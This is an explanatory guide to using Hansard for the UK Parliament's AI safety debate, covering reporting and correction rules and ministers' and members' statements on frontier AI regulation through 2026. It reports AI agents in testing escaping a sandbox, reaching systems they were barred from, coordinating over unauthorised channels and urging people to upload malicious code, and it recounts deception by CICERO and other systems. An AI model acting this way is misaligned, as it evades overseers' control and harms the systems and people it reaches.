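# Hansard as a source on the UK Parliament's AI safety debate

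## What is Hansard, and how does a speech become the official record?

Hansard, formally the Official Report, is the edited, substantially verbatim report of proceedings in the House of Commons and the House of Lords, the two chambers of the UK Parliament. It records speeches, each House's decisions and, when members vote in a division, the names on each side. Parliament publishes it free online.

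For someone studying AI policy, Hansard's main use is as a source for the government's position. Ministers announce policy on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) in many places, but in Parliament they have to answer people who disagree with them, and Hansard prints the question and answer together, with the date. The House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Correcting the record* (2023) also quotes the Commons' expectation that ministers tell the House the truth as far as they know it and correct inadvertent errors at the earliest opportunity. Hansard is also useful for following MPs and peers outside government who have argued for AI legislation, because newspapers seldom report their speeches at length.

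Hansard is named after Thomas Curson Hansard, who printed *Parliamentary Debates* for the radical journalist William Cobbett. Cobbett began publishing it in 1804, and bankruptcy forced him to sell it to Hansard in 1812. According to Vice and Farrell's *The History of Hansard*, it was compiled largely from newspapers and had no regular reporters of its own until 1878. By the late 19th century it gave the speeches of ministers and other leading figures in full and summarised most of the rest. The family sold the business in 1888, and the private contractors who followed did little better. In 1907 a Commons select committee recommended that the House employ its own reporters, and in 1909 both Houses began to publish an official report with their own staff. Everything said in Parliament about AI therefore dates from the period of full, first-person reporting.

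### From the chamber to the page

Reporters work in relays. Each sits in the chamber for five to ten minutes, then leaves to write up that turn while a colleague takes over. Marc Alexander, a linguist who occasionally shadowed reporters over seven years, writes in *Speech in the British Hansard* (2023) that they have 45 minutes to write up a five-minute turn. They work from digital audio but still have to be in the room, because a microphone may miss the first words of a speech and a camera may not show whom a member is pointing at. Reporters also listen for heckles, which they include only if the person speaking responds to them, and note names and terms to look up afterwards. If something is still unclear, they can send the member a note asking for clarification or for the text of the speech.

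According to the Hansard website, a "rolling" version goes online in instalments, within about three hours of a member speaking. The full record of the day, the "daily part", follows the next morning and adds column numbers. Hansard prints two columns to a page and numbers the columns instead of the pages, so a reference takes the form "Official Report, 9 February 2022, Vol. 708, c. 944". Vice and Farrell call the rolling version a draft, so a quotation copied from it on the evening of a debate needs checking against the daily part.

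### How close is the text to the speech?

A Commons committee set out Hansard's editing rule in 1893, and the 1907 committee repeated it. The rule requires a report which, "though not strictly verbatim, is substantially the verbatim report". Reporters leave out repetitions and redundancies and correct obvious mistakes, but they must omit "nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech or illustrates the argument".

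Suppose an MP says, "I mean, the Government is, the Government is going to give an assurance to this chamber that companies won't release these very, very powerful models until somebody's actually tested them, and I think that's a year away." Under the rule, Hansard might print, "The Government will assure this House that companies will not release these very powerful models until somebody has tested them, and I think that is a year away."

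Most of those changes are routine edits of the kind Alexander observed. The reporter removes the filler, the false start and the doubled "very", shortens "give an assurance to" to "assure", and replaces "this chamber" with the conventional "this House". Deciding whether to keep "I think" is harder. Reporters often cut the phrase when it is only a verbal habit and keep it when it shows how firmly the speaker holds the view. Here it stays because it marks the date as an estimate. The reporter's judgement on this can matter in debates about AI, because much of the disagreement is about how sure anyone can be.

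The linguists Stef Slembrouck, in 1992, and Mollin, in *The Hansard hazard* (2007), compared the printed text with recordings. Alexander, reporting both studies, lists what Hansard tends to leave out: repetition, hesitations, contractions, the general "you", the "going to" future, and often intensifiers and words such as "this" and "these". *The Increased Effect of Elections and Changing Prime Ministers on Topics Discussed* (Alexander and Alexander, 2021), a statistical study of the Australian parliament, cites Mollin for the conclusion that the differences would affect only specialised linguistic analysis. Coventry University's *More modern method needed to record parliamentary debate, research suggests* (2018) describes a more critical study, in which Michael Cribb and Shivani Rochford found that Hansard tends to under-represent spoken discourse. The two findings are compatible, because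 the omissions matter a lot to someone relying on Hansard alone to study a minister's tone or hesitation, but very little to someone asking whether the minister promised a bill.

Feldman's *Unfit for Hansard?* (October 2025) found few cases at Westminster of remarks being removed outright rather than tidied, and most were from wartime. In August 1916 an MP let slip the name of a town while discussing anti-aircraft guns, and Hansard has only "a certain city on the East Coast". Britain's chief press censor later described cutting security details from speeches during the Second World War, including some of Winston Churchill's. The clearest peacetime example is from January 2008, when the Speaker (the MP who chairs the Commons) struck out a shouted obscenity that Hansard had attributed to the wrong member.

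Feldman also describes members trying to improve their own words. In 1966 the Chancellor of the Exchequer deleted a passage that farmers might have taken as a slur. The reporters accepted the deletion, but the Speaker and the Editor of Hansard overruled them and restored the words. In 1991 a member of the Prime Minister's staff secured a change to one of the Prime Minister's answers. On 7 May the Speaker told the Commons that the change was not an acceptable correction and that, under a long-standing ruling, tape recordings are not a check on the Official Report (Hansard, 1991). A researcher can compare a speech with the video, and should if a phrase is in dispute, but the House treats the printed text as the record.

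None of these cases involved technology policy, and an unexplained gap in an AI debate is far more likely to be ordinary editing than suppression.

### Correcting errors of fact

Hansard's faithful record of speeches includes members' mistakes. Members also have legal protection for what they say in Parliament, so nobody can sue an MP for making a false claim about an AI company in a debate. James Sunderland, a member of the House of Commons Procedure Committee, said in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that "there is nothing really preventing us from talking complete nonsense in the Chamber".

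Hansard staff fix trivial slips silently. Jack Homer, the Editor, gave the committee the example of an MP who says that a constituent turns 100 tomorrow when the birthday is the day after. Staff refuse to fix a mistake if somebody has already replied based on it. If an MP misstates a figure in a question to a minister and the minister's answer relies on it, staff cannot quietly change the figure, because the answer would no longer fit the question.

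Since 2007, ministers have had a formal procedure for larger corrections. The minister submits a written correction, and Hansard publishes it on a corrections page, with links between the error and the correction in both directions. The House of Commons Procedure Committee counted an average of 1.06 such corrections per sitting day between 2007 and 2022. The procedure covers only facts, so a minister who wants to add information or clarify a policy has to make a written statement instead.

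Other MPs had no such procedure. They could correct a mistake by raising a point of order, which is an appeal to the Speaker during a sitting, but Hansard did not link it to the original speech, so readers of that speech would not see the correction. The committee recommended in June 2023 that all MPs should be able to use the ministers' system. The Commons approved the report on 24 October 2023, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Correcting the Record* (2023). Full Fact, a fact-checking charity that had campaigned for the change with a petition of 50,000 signatures, gives its view in *Parliamentary corrections system overhaul* (2024). The Speaker announced the new arrangements, which cover MPs but not peers, in Hansard's *Tuesday 16th April 2024* (2024). Any MP can now submit a written correction, which is footnoted in the printed edition, linked online, and included in a central list that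 Parliament updates weekly. Corrections made by point of order or written ministerial statement now get the same links.

Members can correct Hansard only if what they said was wrong when they said it. UK Parliament's *Making a correction to Hansard* gives the example of a council repair budget. An MP who said £60,000 when the figure was £50,000 may correct it, but an MP whose figure was right at the time and has since changed may not. This matters for AI in particular, because a minister's account of what AI models could do in early 2024 may now be badly out of date but will have no footnote correcting it.

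The other limit is that nobody can force a correction. Full Fact wanted the Speaker to act when MPs refuse to correct misleading statements, but the House of Commons Procedure Committee rejected the idea. It thought members had enough ways to challenge one another, and that many disputes about accuracy are really differences of opinion. Tom Goldsmith, a senior Commons official, had warned the committee in evidence that compulsion would restrict members' freedom of speech. This is a reasonable defence of debate, but it means readers can't assume a claim is true because it has no correction footnote. Sir Stephen Timms, an MP, complained that Boris Johnson, as Prime Minister, had made twelve incorrect statements about employment that nobody had clearly corrected in Hansard.

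### The kinds of proceeding

Parliament discusses AI under several procedures, which carry different weight. The table lists the ones readers are most likely to encounter.

| Proceeding | Who chooses the subject | Who replies | Can a vote follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral question (either House) | The MP or peer asking | A minister, who then takes short supplementary questions | No |
| Oral ministerial statement | The government | The minister takes questions after speaking | No |
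| Written ministerial statement | The government | Nobody; Hansard prints the text | No |
| Westminster Hall debate (Commons) | Usually a backbench MP, or a committee of MPs | A minister | Not on the subject itself |
| Backbench Business debate (Commons) | A committee of MPs who are not ministers | A minister | Yes, if the motion asks the House to take a view |
| Opposition day debate (Commons) | An opposition party | A minister | Yes |
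| Take-note motion (Lords) | Usually the peer who moves it, sometimes the government | A minister | By convention, no |
| Question for Short Debate (Lords) | The peer asking | A minister | No |
| Private member's bill (either House) | The MP or peer who introduces it | A minister gives the government's view in the main debate | Yes |

A backbencher is a member who holds no government post and does not speak for the opposition leadership. Westminster Hall debates are held away from the main Commons chamber and include debates on public petitions. Homer named these petition debates among the most-read pages in Hansard. The Lords equivalent of Westminster Hall is the Grand Committee, where peers hold short debates and examine some bills in detail but cannot hold a division.

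Most of these proceedings do not end in a vote, so a debate in which a dozen members call for binding rules on AI developers shows only what those members wanted, not how the other MPs or peers would have voted. The minister's reply is usually the most consequential part, because it commits the government to a position that members can quote back later. Opposition day debates are more confrontational. The House of Commons Procedure Committee describes one in June 2012 that ran for three hours and ended in a division the Opposition had forced.

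The Hansard entry for the introduction of a private member's bill is easy to misread, because it shows only that somebody proposed a law. Introducing a bill is a formality that may take up a line or two, with no debate. An MP can also ask permission to introduce one in a speech of up to ten minutes, to which one opponent may respond but no minister does. Any debate on the bill, and any government response, will be in a later entry.

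### What lies outside the debate record

Some of what the government tells Parliament about AI never appears in Hansard. The largest gap is written answers, which are departments' replies to written questions from MPs and peers. Hansard stopped publishing them in October 2014, and Parliament now puts them in a separate database. These answers often include details that ministers leave out when speaking in the chamber, such as a budget, a date or a statement that no decision has been made yet. Someone who searches only the debates may therefore wrongly conclude that the government said nothing.

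Hansard's other big omission is select committees, the small cross-party groups that investigate a subject and question witnesses. Hansard staff transcribe the sessions, but the transcripts go on each committee's own page, including the Prime Minister's committee evidence of 30 November 2026. Commons committees that go through bills line by line also have their own reports, separate from the daily record of the chamber. If a bill on AI reached that stage, those reports would contain the most detailed argument over its wording.

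## What have ministers told Parliament about AI safety?

Since November 2023, ministers from two governments have told Parliament that frontier AI carries serious risks and that the state needs its own experts to test it. They have been less consistent about whether the companies building it should face binding rules. Conservative ministers said a law would come eventually. Labour promised one in 2024 but had not introduced it by October 2026.

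### Bletchley and the new institute

The government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and reported to Parliament on 9 November. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records the oral statement to the Commons by Michelle Donelan, the Science, Innovation and Technology Secretary. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is a longer written statement to the Commons by Paul Scully, a more junior minister, with the reference number HCWS21. A minister repeated the text to the Lords in a statement numbered HLWS22.

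Donelan told MPs that 28 countries, including China, and the European Union had signed the Bletchley declaration on the safe development and use of AI. She said the government's frontier AI taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body, funded for the rest of the decade, that would research future risks and test companies' models. She put most emphasis on an agreement that governments would test models before release, calling it "truly a game changer".

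Scully described the same agreement more cautiously, saying that the companies at the summit had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and that countries would develop their own testing "depending on their circumstances". Quoting only the oral statement would make the deal sound firmer than it was.

Matt Rodda, replying for Labour, pointed out that all the commitments were voluntary. He asked how the government would bring in a new company with advanced capabilities, and what would happen if an existing participant stopped cooperating. Labour wanted binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. Donelan replied that a bill would take about a year, while the next models were due within six months, and that ministers needed to understand the risks before legislating. Her reply explained why the government had started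 with a voluntary deal, but not what would happen if a company stopped cooperating. When Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Science and Technology Committee, also pressed her on this, she said that "we will eventually have to legislate" but need not rush.

Ministers made two further statements before the 2024 election. Donelan's *AI Safety Research* (2024), a written statement of 16 April, reported an agreement for the British and American safety institutes to work together. Hansard's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records a statement to the Commons on 23 May by Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister, about the follow-up summit in Seoul.

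The institute changed its name under Labour. Peter Kyle, then Science, Innovation and Technology Secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, according to his letter to a select committee chair (Kyle, 2025). He informed Parliament ten days later, in written statement HCWS462. The Commons had been in recess for at least part of that time. The statement is easy to miss in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2025) because it comes near the end of a long page that opens with steel and arts funding. The version repeated to the Lords has its own page, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

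Kyle said the new name better reflected priorities the staff had "always focused on", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, mount cyber-attacks or commit fraud. He said their work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". In a broader statement in 2023, Scully had listed bias and misinformation among the risks the institute would explore, alongside loss of control (AI systems escaping human direction). Kyle still included loss of control, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves". He also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said the institute would test models from any country.

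### The promised AI law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) notes a similar commitment in the 2024 King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws.

The pledge concerned the companies that build the models. Most existing regulation instead covers how AI is used, so the data protection regulator deals with its use of personal data and the medicines regulator with its use in medical devices. Ministers call this regulation "at the point of use", and over the next two years they pointed to it more and more when members asked about the promised law.

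On 25 June 2025 an MP asked Chris Bryant, the Minister for Data Protection and Telecoms, when he planned to bring forward legislative proposals on AI. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives his reply: "As soon as we have legislative proposals on AI, we will introduce them". He gave no date but spoke as though proposals would come. But the MP's follow-up was about copyright, so perhaps neither of them had frontier models in mind.

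On 22 January 2026, Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, a Labour peer, reminded the Lords that the government had promised to consult and legislate on superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human abilities across nearly all intellectual tasks) and asked for a timetable. Lord Leong, a government whip, gave no timetable in his answer (Hansard, 2026). He described a "proportionate, context-based approach to regulation", in which existing regulators apply principles such as safety and fairness in their own sectors.

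Four days later Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, quoted the manifesto to Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister, and complained that the government had produced neither a consultation nor a draft bill in 18 months. According to Hansard, she replied, "We do not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions". She promised to keep peers informed about any consultation "ahead of any potential legislation". Earlier in the exchange she had said that the "vast majority" of AI should be regulated at the point of use, which still allowed separate rules for a few frontier developers.

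On 3 February Baroness Berger, another Labour peer, asked Leong when regulation would come. According to Hansard, he replied, "We will legislate where necessary", and added that the government would do so carefully and without stifling innovation.

The Commons returned to the subject on 20 May. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP whose question is in Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), asked what the government was doing to ensure that AI was developed responsibly. In the text republished by Westminster Brief, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, listed the AI Security Institute, a wider industry of firms that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use". He did not use the phrase "vast majority" this time. When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?", Narayan pointed to the AI opportunities action plan, the government's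 programme for expanding the AI industry, and said the government had delivered 75% of it.

Narayan mentioned one new law, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which gives ministers powers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. The Act falls well short of the manifesto pledge. Rough describes the powers as relating particularly to harm from illegal AI-generated content. As of October 2026, ministers had not used them.

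By 16 July, ministers had a standard answer on legislation. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the Lords that "we will legislate where we need to" and gave the Online Safety Act as an example of the government having done so. When a peer suggested that an AI bill would bring clarity and consistency, the minister answered that the government would always look for gaps in the law and "act if we need to". Another peer asked whether the new Prime Minister supported the current approach, but the minister did not answer that question.

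In June 2025 ministers were still referring to forthcoming proposals, but by July 2026 they said they would legislate only if they found a need. The change was not entirely steady, as Leong's answer on 22 January was less encouraging than Lloyd's four days later, though small differences between ministers may reflect only their briefing notes. No minister in the six exchanges withdrew the manifesto pledge or explained why the need for legislation stated in the 2024 manifesto was now in doubt.

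Ministers defend their approach by arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that a hospital using it to read scans faces different problems from a school using it to plan lessons. This argument is weaker for frontier models, because some of the dangers arise while a company is developing and testing a model, before any hospital or school has it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, made a related criticism in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee called the law "patchy and confused", found that it fails to target those who create AI systems, and asked for immediate action.

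### Questions about superintelligence

Ministers also discussed superintelligence in the Lords in early 2026. Lloyd said on 26 January that people still disagreed about how to define it and whether anyone could achieve it. Leong went further on 3 February, telling peers that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. Berger then thanked him for indicating that superintelligent AI "is expected to emerge" within a couple of years. He had not said that, but he did not correct her. A reader who finds only her question in a search could easily mistake her paraphrase for the government's forecast.

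When members asked about control, ministers usually described the institute's work. Lloyd said that it was tracking AI capabilities that would test the limits of human control, and Leong said it had run more than 30 tests in the previous couple of months against "red lines" such as self-replication and deception. But when Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked on 22 January what specific mechanisms would keep humans in control of autonomous systems, Leong talked about the moon landing, Henry Ford and £500 million for British AI companies, and did not name a mechanism.

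A written answer a month later was also cautious. An MP asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks to the country, would include loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence* (25 February 2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the government kept all entries under review.

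### AI agents acting beyond their instructions

On 7 September 2026 Narayan, now Minister of State for AI, made written statement HCWS314, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), about incidents over the summer in which control of AI agents had failed. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks using digital tools with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had each reported at least one incident.

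The agents had got round technical controls, and one had used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. Some had reached real systems they were not supposed to enter. In one case, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days through channels they were not meant to have. Others had tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code to the internet.

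Narayan also listed circumstances that made the incidents less alarming. All of them occurred in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and some models that reached the real internet still treated it as a simulation. He wrote that existing security practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents", but also that every organisation affected had met the cyber security standards in its jurisdiction. Both statements can be true if the first is about containing the agents and the second is about defending their targets. In that case, a company that follows the rules still depends on others to run their tests carefully.

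He did not name Hugging Face, the machine-learning company that OpenAI's agents had hacked. Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had named it three days earlier in a letter to him, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. HCWS314 contains no direct answer to either question.

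The commitments in the statement varied in firmness:

- The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not say how it would divide the money.
- The institute had stopped the relevant work after its own incident, investigated and published the results. It was now tightening limits on internet access and adding real-time monitoring to its tests.
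- Ministers would "consider" whether to strengthen protections through existing cyber security frameworks, a forthcoming statutory code or technical guidance.

Ministers did not commit to regulating frontier developers. In a letter to another committee chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left a law possible.

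Narayan followed this with a second written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (HCWS357), on 12 October 2026. He said that the government was "developing our plans" for responding when agents cause serious harm. He also reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments. More significantly, ministers were considering whether to strengthen the regime in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, to deal with loss-of-control risks. The changes under consideration included ways to identify and report near misses. The bill is mainly about protecting essential services such as health, energy and water.

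In the same statement, Narayan said that ministers had been working with the labs and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. In June, a minister had told the Lords that the institute was among a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a peer pointed out in July that the institute cannot compel companies to engage with it, so the government would have to rely on persuasion if a developer refused.

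### The request for a regular question slot

On 5 October, Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked whether the procedures of the House of Lords were responsive enough to the speed of AI development, and whether the Procedure and Privileges Committee would try a regular question slot on the subject. Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede, the Senior Deputy Speaker, answered on 14 October that the committee had no plans to do so (Nagaraju and Ponsonby, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, HL3851). He was giving the committee's position, not the government's.

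Ponsonby's reason was that peers already had flexible ways to raise fast-moving subjects. He listed topical oral questions, Private Notice Questions (the Lords procedure for urgent matters) and written questions. He added that the government makes regular statements and that ministers may repeat answers to urgent Commons questions. The committee remained open to proposals from peers.

The record partly supports him, since peers had questioned ministers about advanced AI three times in two weeks that winter. But the main problem in those exchanges was the limit on follow-up questions, not how often they took place. Each peer could ask at most one supplementary question, so Ritchie could not ask again when Leong did not give her a timetable. A regular slot would give members another chance to ask an unanswered question, though it would not oblige a minister to answer.

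### The Prime Minister's evidence

Select committees have more time to press a witness. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, on which the chairs of Commons select committees sit. The official transcript is the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Because it is committee evidence, a citation should give its reference, HC 695, and the question number instead of a Hansard column.

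The first question was about a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said that its speed and nature "does indicate" the use of AI tools, and later in the same answer that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, noted that Downing Street used the weaker word "suggested" that day. Quoting only the confirmation would therefore overstate how certain the government was.

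Byrne later asked about companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". According to the copy of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister called for "a new conversation about AI" and read from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him. Self (2026) quotes more of the letter in *Burnham*. The institute's leaders believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once it was under way.

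Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

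A law on frontier developers could require incident reporting and independent checks. According to Downing Street's account, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations. The only bill in that account is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government would add a commitment to it to review whether the new rules should cover the government's own services.

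## What have MPs and peers argued in debates and bills on advanced AI?

Most members who have opened debates on advanced AI have wanted a law to control it, and their demands have grown. In July 2023 a peer asked ministers to set up a research body and give existing regulators more power. By September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers wanted the Prime Minister to support a ban on superintelligence. The evidence members cited also changed, from historical comparisons in 2023 to laboratory tests in 2025 and real break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

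### The Lords debate of July 2023

Lord Ravensdale, an engineer and crossbencher (a peer with no political party), opened a take-note debate on 24 July 2023, about three months before the Bletchley summit. His motion covered "advanced artificial intelligence, associated risks and potential approaches to regulation", according to the Hansard text republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2023).

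Ravensdale had no doubt that AI was useful. He described a project to move hundreds of thousands of design documents for a nuclear reactor to a new computer system. The original plan was for eight graduate engineers to copy everything by hand. His team instead wrote software that did it in months and saved hundreds of thousands of pounds.

Ravensdale took his argument for regulation from the economist Martin Weitzman's work on climate change. Weitzman held that the risk of a catastrophe can justify spending a lot of money now, even if the worst case is unlikely, and Ravensdale thought the same was true of superintelligence. He also compared the present to the position of the Aztecs in 1519, when Cortés's ships appeared after centuries of little change. That comparison shows only that a society can be taken by surprise. Weitzman's argument is stronger because it doesn't require proof that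 superintelligence is likely. But it assumes that the risk is more than negligible and that spending would reduce it, and Ravensdale did not estimate either.

He wanted a new research organisation to study AI and develop regulation in parallel, modelled on the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds high-risk science. He did not ask for detailed rules straight away. He said the government could not regulate something it did not understand, and he doubted that anyone in the chamber had a complete plan. The new organisation would need a lot of computing power. By his account, the government's plans for 2026 would let the British state train one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI had done so.

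In the meantime, he suggested giving legal force to the five principles in the government's March 2023 white paper, which included safety, fairness and accountability. He called the research body, the new powers and the funding "the bones of an AI Bill".

Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, was warier of talk about catastrophe and did not want "scaremongering about the future" to distract from present risks and opportunities. Her committee had just begun an inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and planned to look only three years ahead. She wanted AI companies to pay the news publishers, writers, artists and musicians whose work they used to develop their models. She also warned of "overmighty tech firms releasing technologies they cannot control", and was not against controls.

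Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, rejected the idea that regulation and innovation are opposites. He argued that companies that expect rules eventually can plan better if the government says early what the rules will be. He also asked how Britain could shape an international legal framework "when our own is still largely hypothetical". Lord Kakkar, a crossbencher, spoke only about healthcare. He said that AI trained on hospital data will make mistakes and may discriminate if hospitals record the data in different ways and some groups of patients are missing from it. He asked whether the rules for medical devices, which regulators also apply to medical AI, were strict enough.

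Viscount Camrose, the technology minister in the Lords, defended the government's white paper, which asked existing regulators to apply the five principles without any new legal duty but left room to add one later. Ravensdale got more of what he wanted on research. In November the government announced the AI Safety Institute, which does much of the work he had described, but put it inside the technology department. Ravensdale had told peers that folding the research into a department was "simply not going to work".

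### Westminster Hall, December 2025

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 (text in Parallel Parliament, 2025). He spoke and took interventions for about 24 minutes, after which the chair limited other backbenchers to three minutes each. His speech is therefore by far the fullest argument in the debate, and his critics had little time to answer it.

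Mohamed thanked campaigners from PauseAI for helping him prepare. He defined AI safety as the possibility that AI systems could directly harm or kill people through weapons, cyber-attacks, biological threats or escape from human control. Before discussing those dangers, he praised AI's benefits, including faster analysis of hospital scans and AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

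Mohamed argued that AI poses a risk of extinction because companies openly aim to build systems that match or exceed the best human abilities in every field, and also want AI to speed up their own research. If they succeed, he said, each generation of AI could help build the next, and superintelligence might follow soon after human-level AI. People might then be unable to stop it. He cited warnings from the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

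He also gave examples of AI systems already deceiving people. CICERO, built by Meta to play the board game Diplomacy, formed alliances and broke them when that helped it win. Another system got a human to approve something by pretending to be visually impaired. He said that in 2024 another got round the containment of its own test. These cases show that AI can deceive people or get past a barrier to reach a goal, but they are far from showing that it could defeat every human attempt to stop it. Still, the last example looks more serious after the incidents with AI agents that Narayan reported to Parliament nine months later.

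Mohamed complained that "a sandwich has more regulation than AI companies". He said the AI Security Institute depended on the companies' goodwill, and cited the European Union, California and New York as places that had made rules without giving up on innovation. He asked for a cross-party AI bill and suggested a select committee on AI.

Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, intervened several times. She began with the usual argument against a new law, that existing British law already applies to AI. But she had worked for the communications regulator Ofcom when governments chose not to regulate the internet for fear of harming innovation. She said a few large companies had since taken over much of it, leaving it less varied, less creative and less safe than people might want. The comparison is a useful reply to ministers who worry about innovation,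 because it suggests that a lack of rules can also reduce competition. It is weaker on loss of control over AI, which has no close parallel in the history of the internet.

Onwurah was less keen on a new select committee because existing committees were already examining AI in their own fields. Mohamed replied that AI affected every part of government and that the committees needed to work together.

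Other MPs spoke about harms that people already experience. Danny Chambers, a Liberal Democrat, said chatbots had given people with eating disorders advice on losing more weight. Julie Minns, a Labour MP, raised the risk of mistranslation if developers build sign language tools without involving deaf users. Sarah Russell, also Labour, gave examples of bias, such as AI suggesting lower hourly rates to female freelancers than to men. She also worried that nobody fully understands the models and that armed forces are building them into military equipment. Ayoub Khan, an independent, put artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human ability across most tasks) among the greatest threats to society. A researcher counting speeches in this debate should not assume that everyone who asked for regulation did so because of superintelligence.

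Anneliese Dodds, another Labour MP, tried to connect regulation with the government's plans for growth. In an extract on Parallel Parliament (2025), she welcomed the commitment to use AI widely but said ministers also had to respond to public demand for regulation, because the two were linked. This argument appeals to ministers' own goal of wider AI use, since people may refuse to use AI they do not trust.

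Onwurah said the Secretary of State had told her committee the week before that she would legislate where there was a need, but had not committed to an AI bill. Mohamed and the government therefore agreed that new laws might be necessary, but disagreed about whether they were needed already and how dangerous it would be to wait for clearer evidence.

### Superintelligence in the Lords, January 2026

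On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked in a Question for Short Debate how ministers would keep advanced AI controllable. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had already warned of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Leong replied for the government that advanced AI was now "more than just a technical matter" and had become relevant to national security, the economy and public safety (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

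Three weeks later, on 29 January, Lord Hunt led a debate on a moratorium on superintelligence. Supporters of a moratorium need to show only that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, and that developers might build it before anyone learns how. They do not have to show that it could never be safe, because governments can lift a moratorium later.

In one speech, according to the text republished by Westminster Brief, the speaker cited warnings from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and from the government's own AI Security Institute. Amodei had described future systems "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist" and warned that such AI might let individuals develop biological weapons capable of killing millions of people or, in the worst case, all life on Earth. The institute had written in December 2025 that unintended behaviour by AI systems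 could, at worst, lead to a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The speaker then raised military uses of AI as a particular concern.

Both quotations show that the people closest to the technology take the danger seriously, but neither supports a moratorium by itself. The institute was describing a worst case without saying how likely it was, and Amodei runs a company that is still developing more powerful models. Someone could accept both warnings and still prefer compulsory testing, or strict limits on who can use the models.

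Enforcing a halt is the harder problem. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so they could continue if only Britain imposed one. An international halt would need governments to agree on what developers must stop doing and how to check that they had stopped. The government gave its clearest answer to the idea of prohibiting superintelligence in September, when it responded to Alex Sobel's bill.

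### Was the November 2026 debate the first?

Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru (Welsh nationalist) MP, secured a Backbench Business debate in the Commons chamber for 19 November 2026. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026), published that morning, reported that Lake planned to ask the government for binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", which apparently means AI beyond human control. He also wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead international cooperation, because AI systems are not confined by national borders.

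Lake had stronger evidence available than Mohamed had the year before. According to Davies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all disclosed cases of their AI systems acting without authorisation, and AI agents had breached government systems in Australia and the United States. Lake also mentioned an engineer who had recently left Anthropic and thought superintelligent AI could threaten human existence within the decade. These were Lake's plans before the debate, and members often change a speech or run out of time, so the Hansard report for 19 November is the better source for quoting him.

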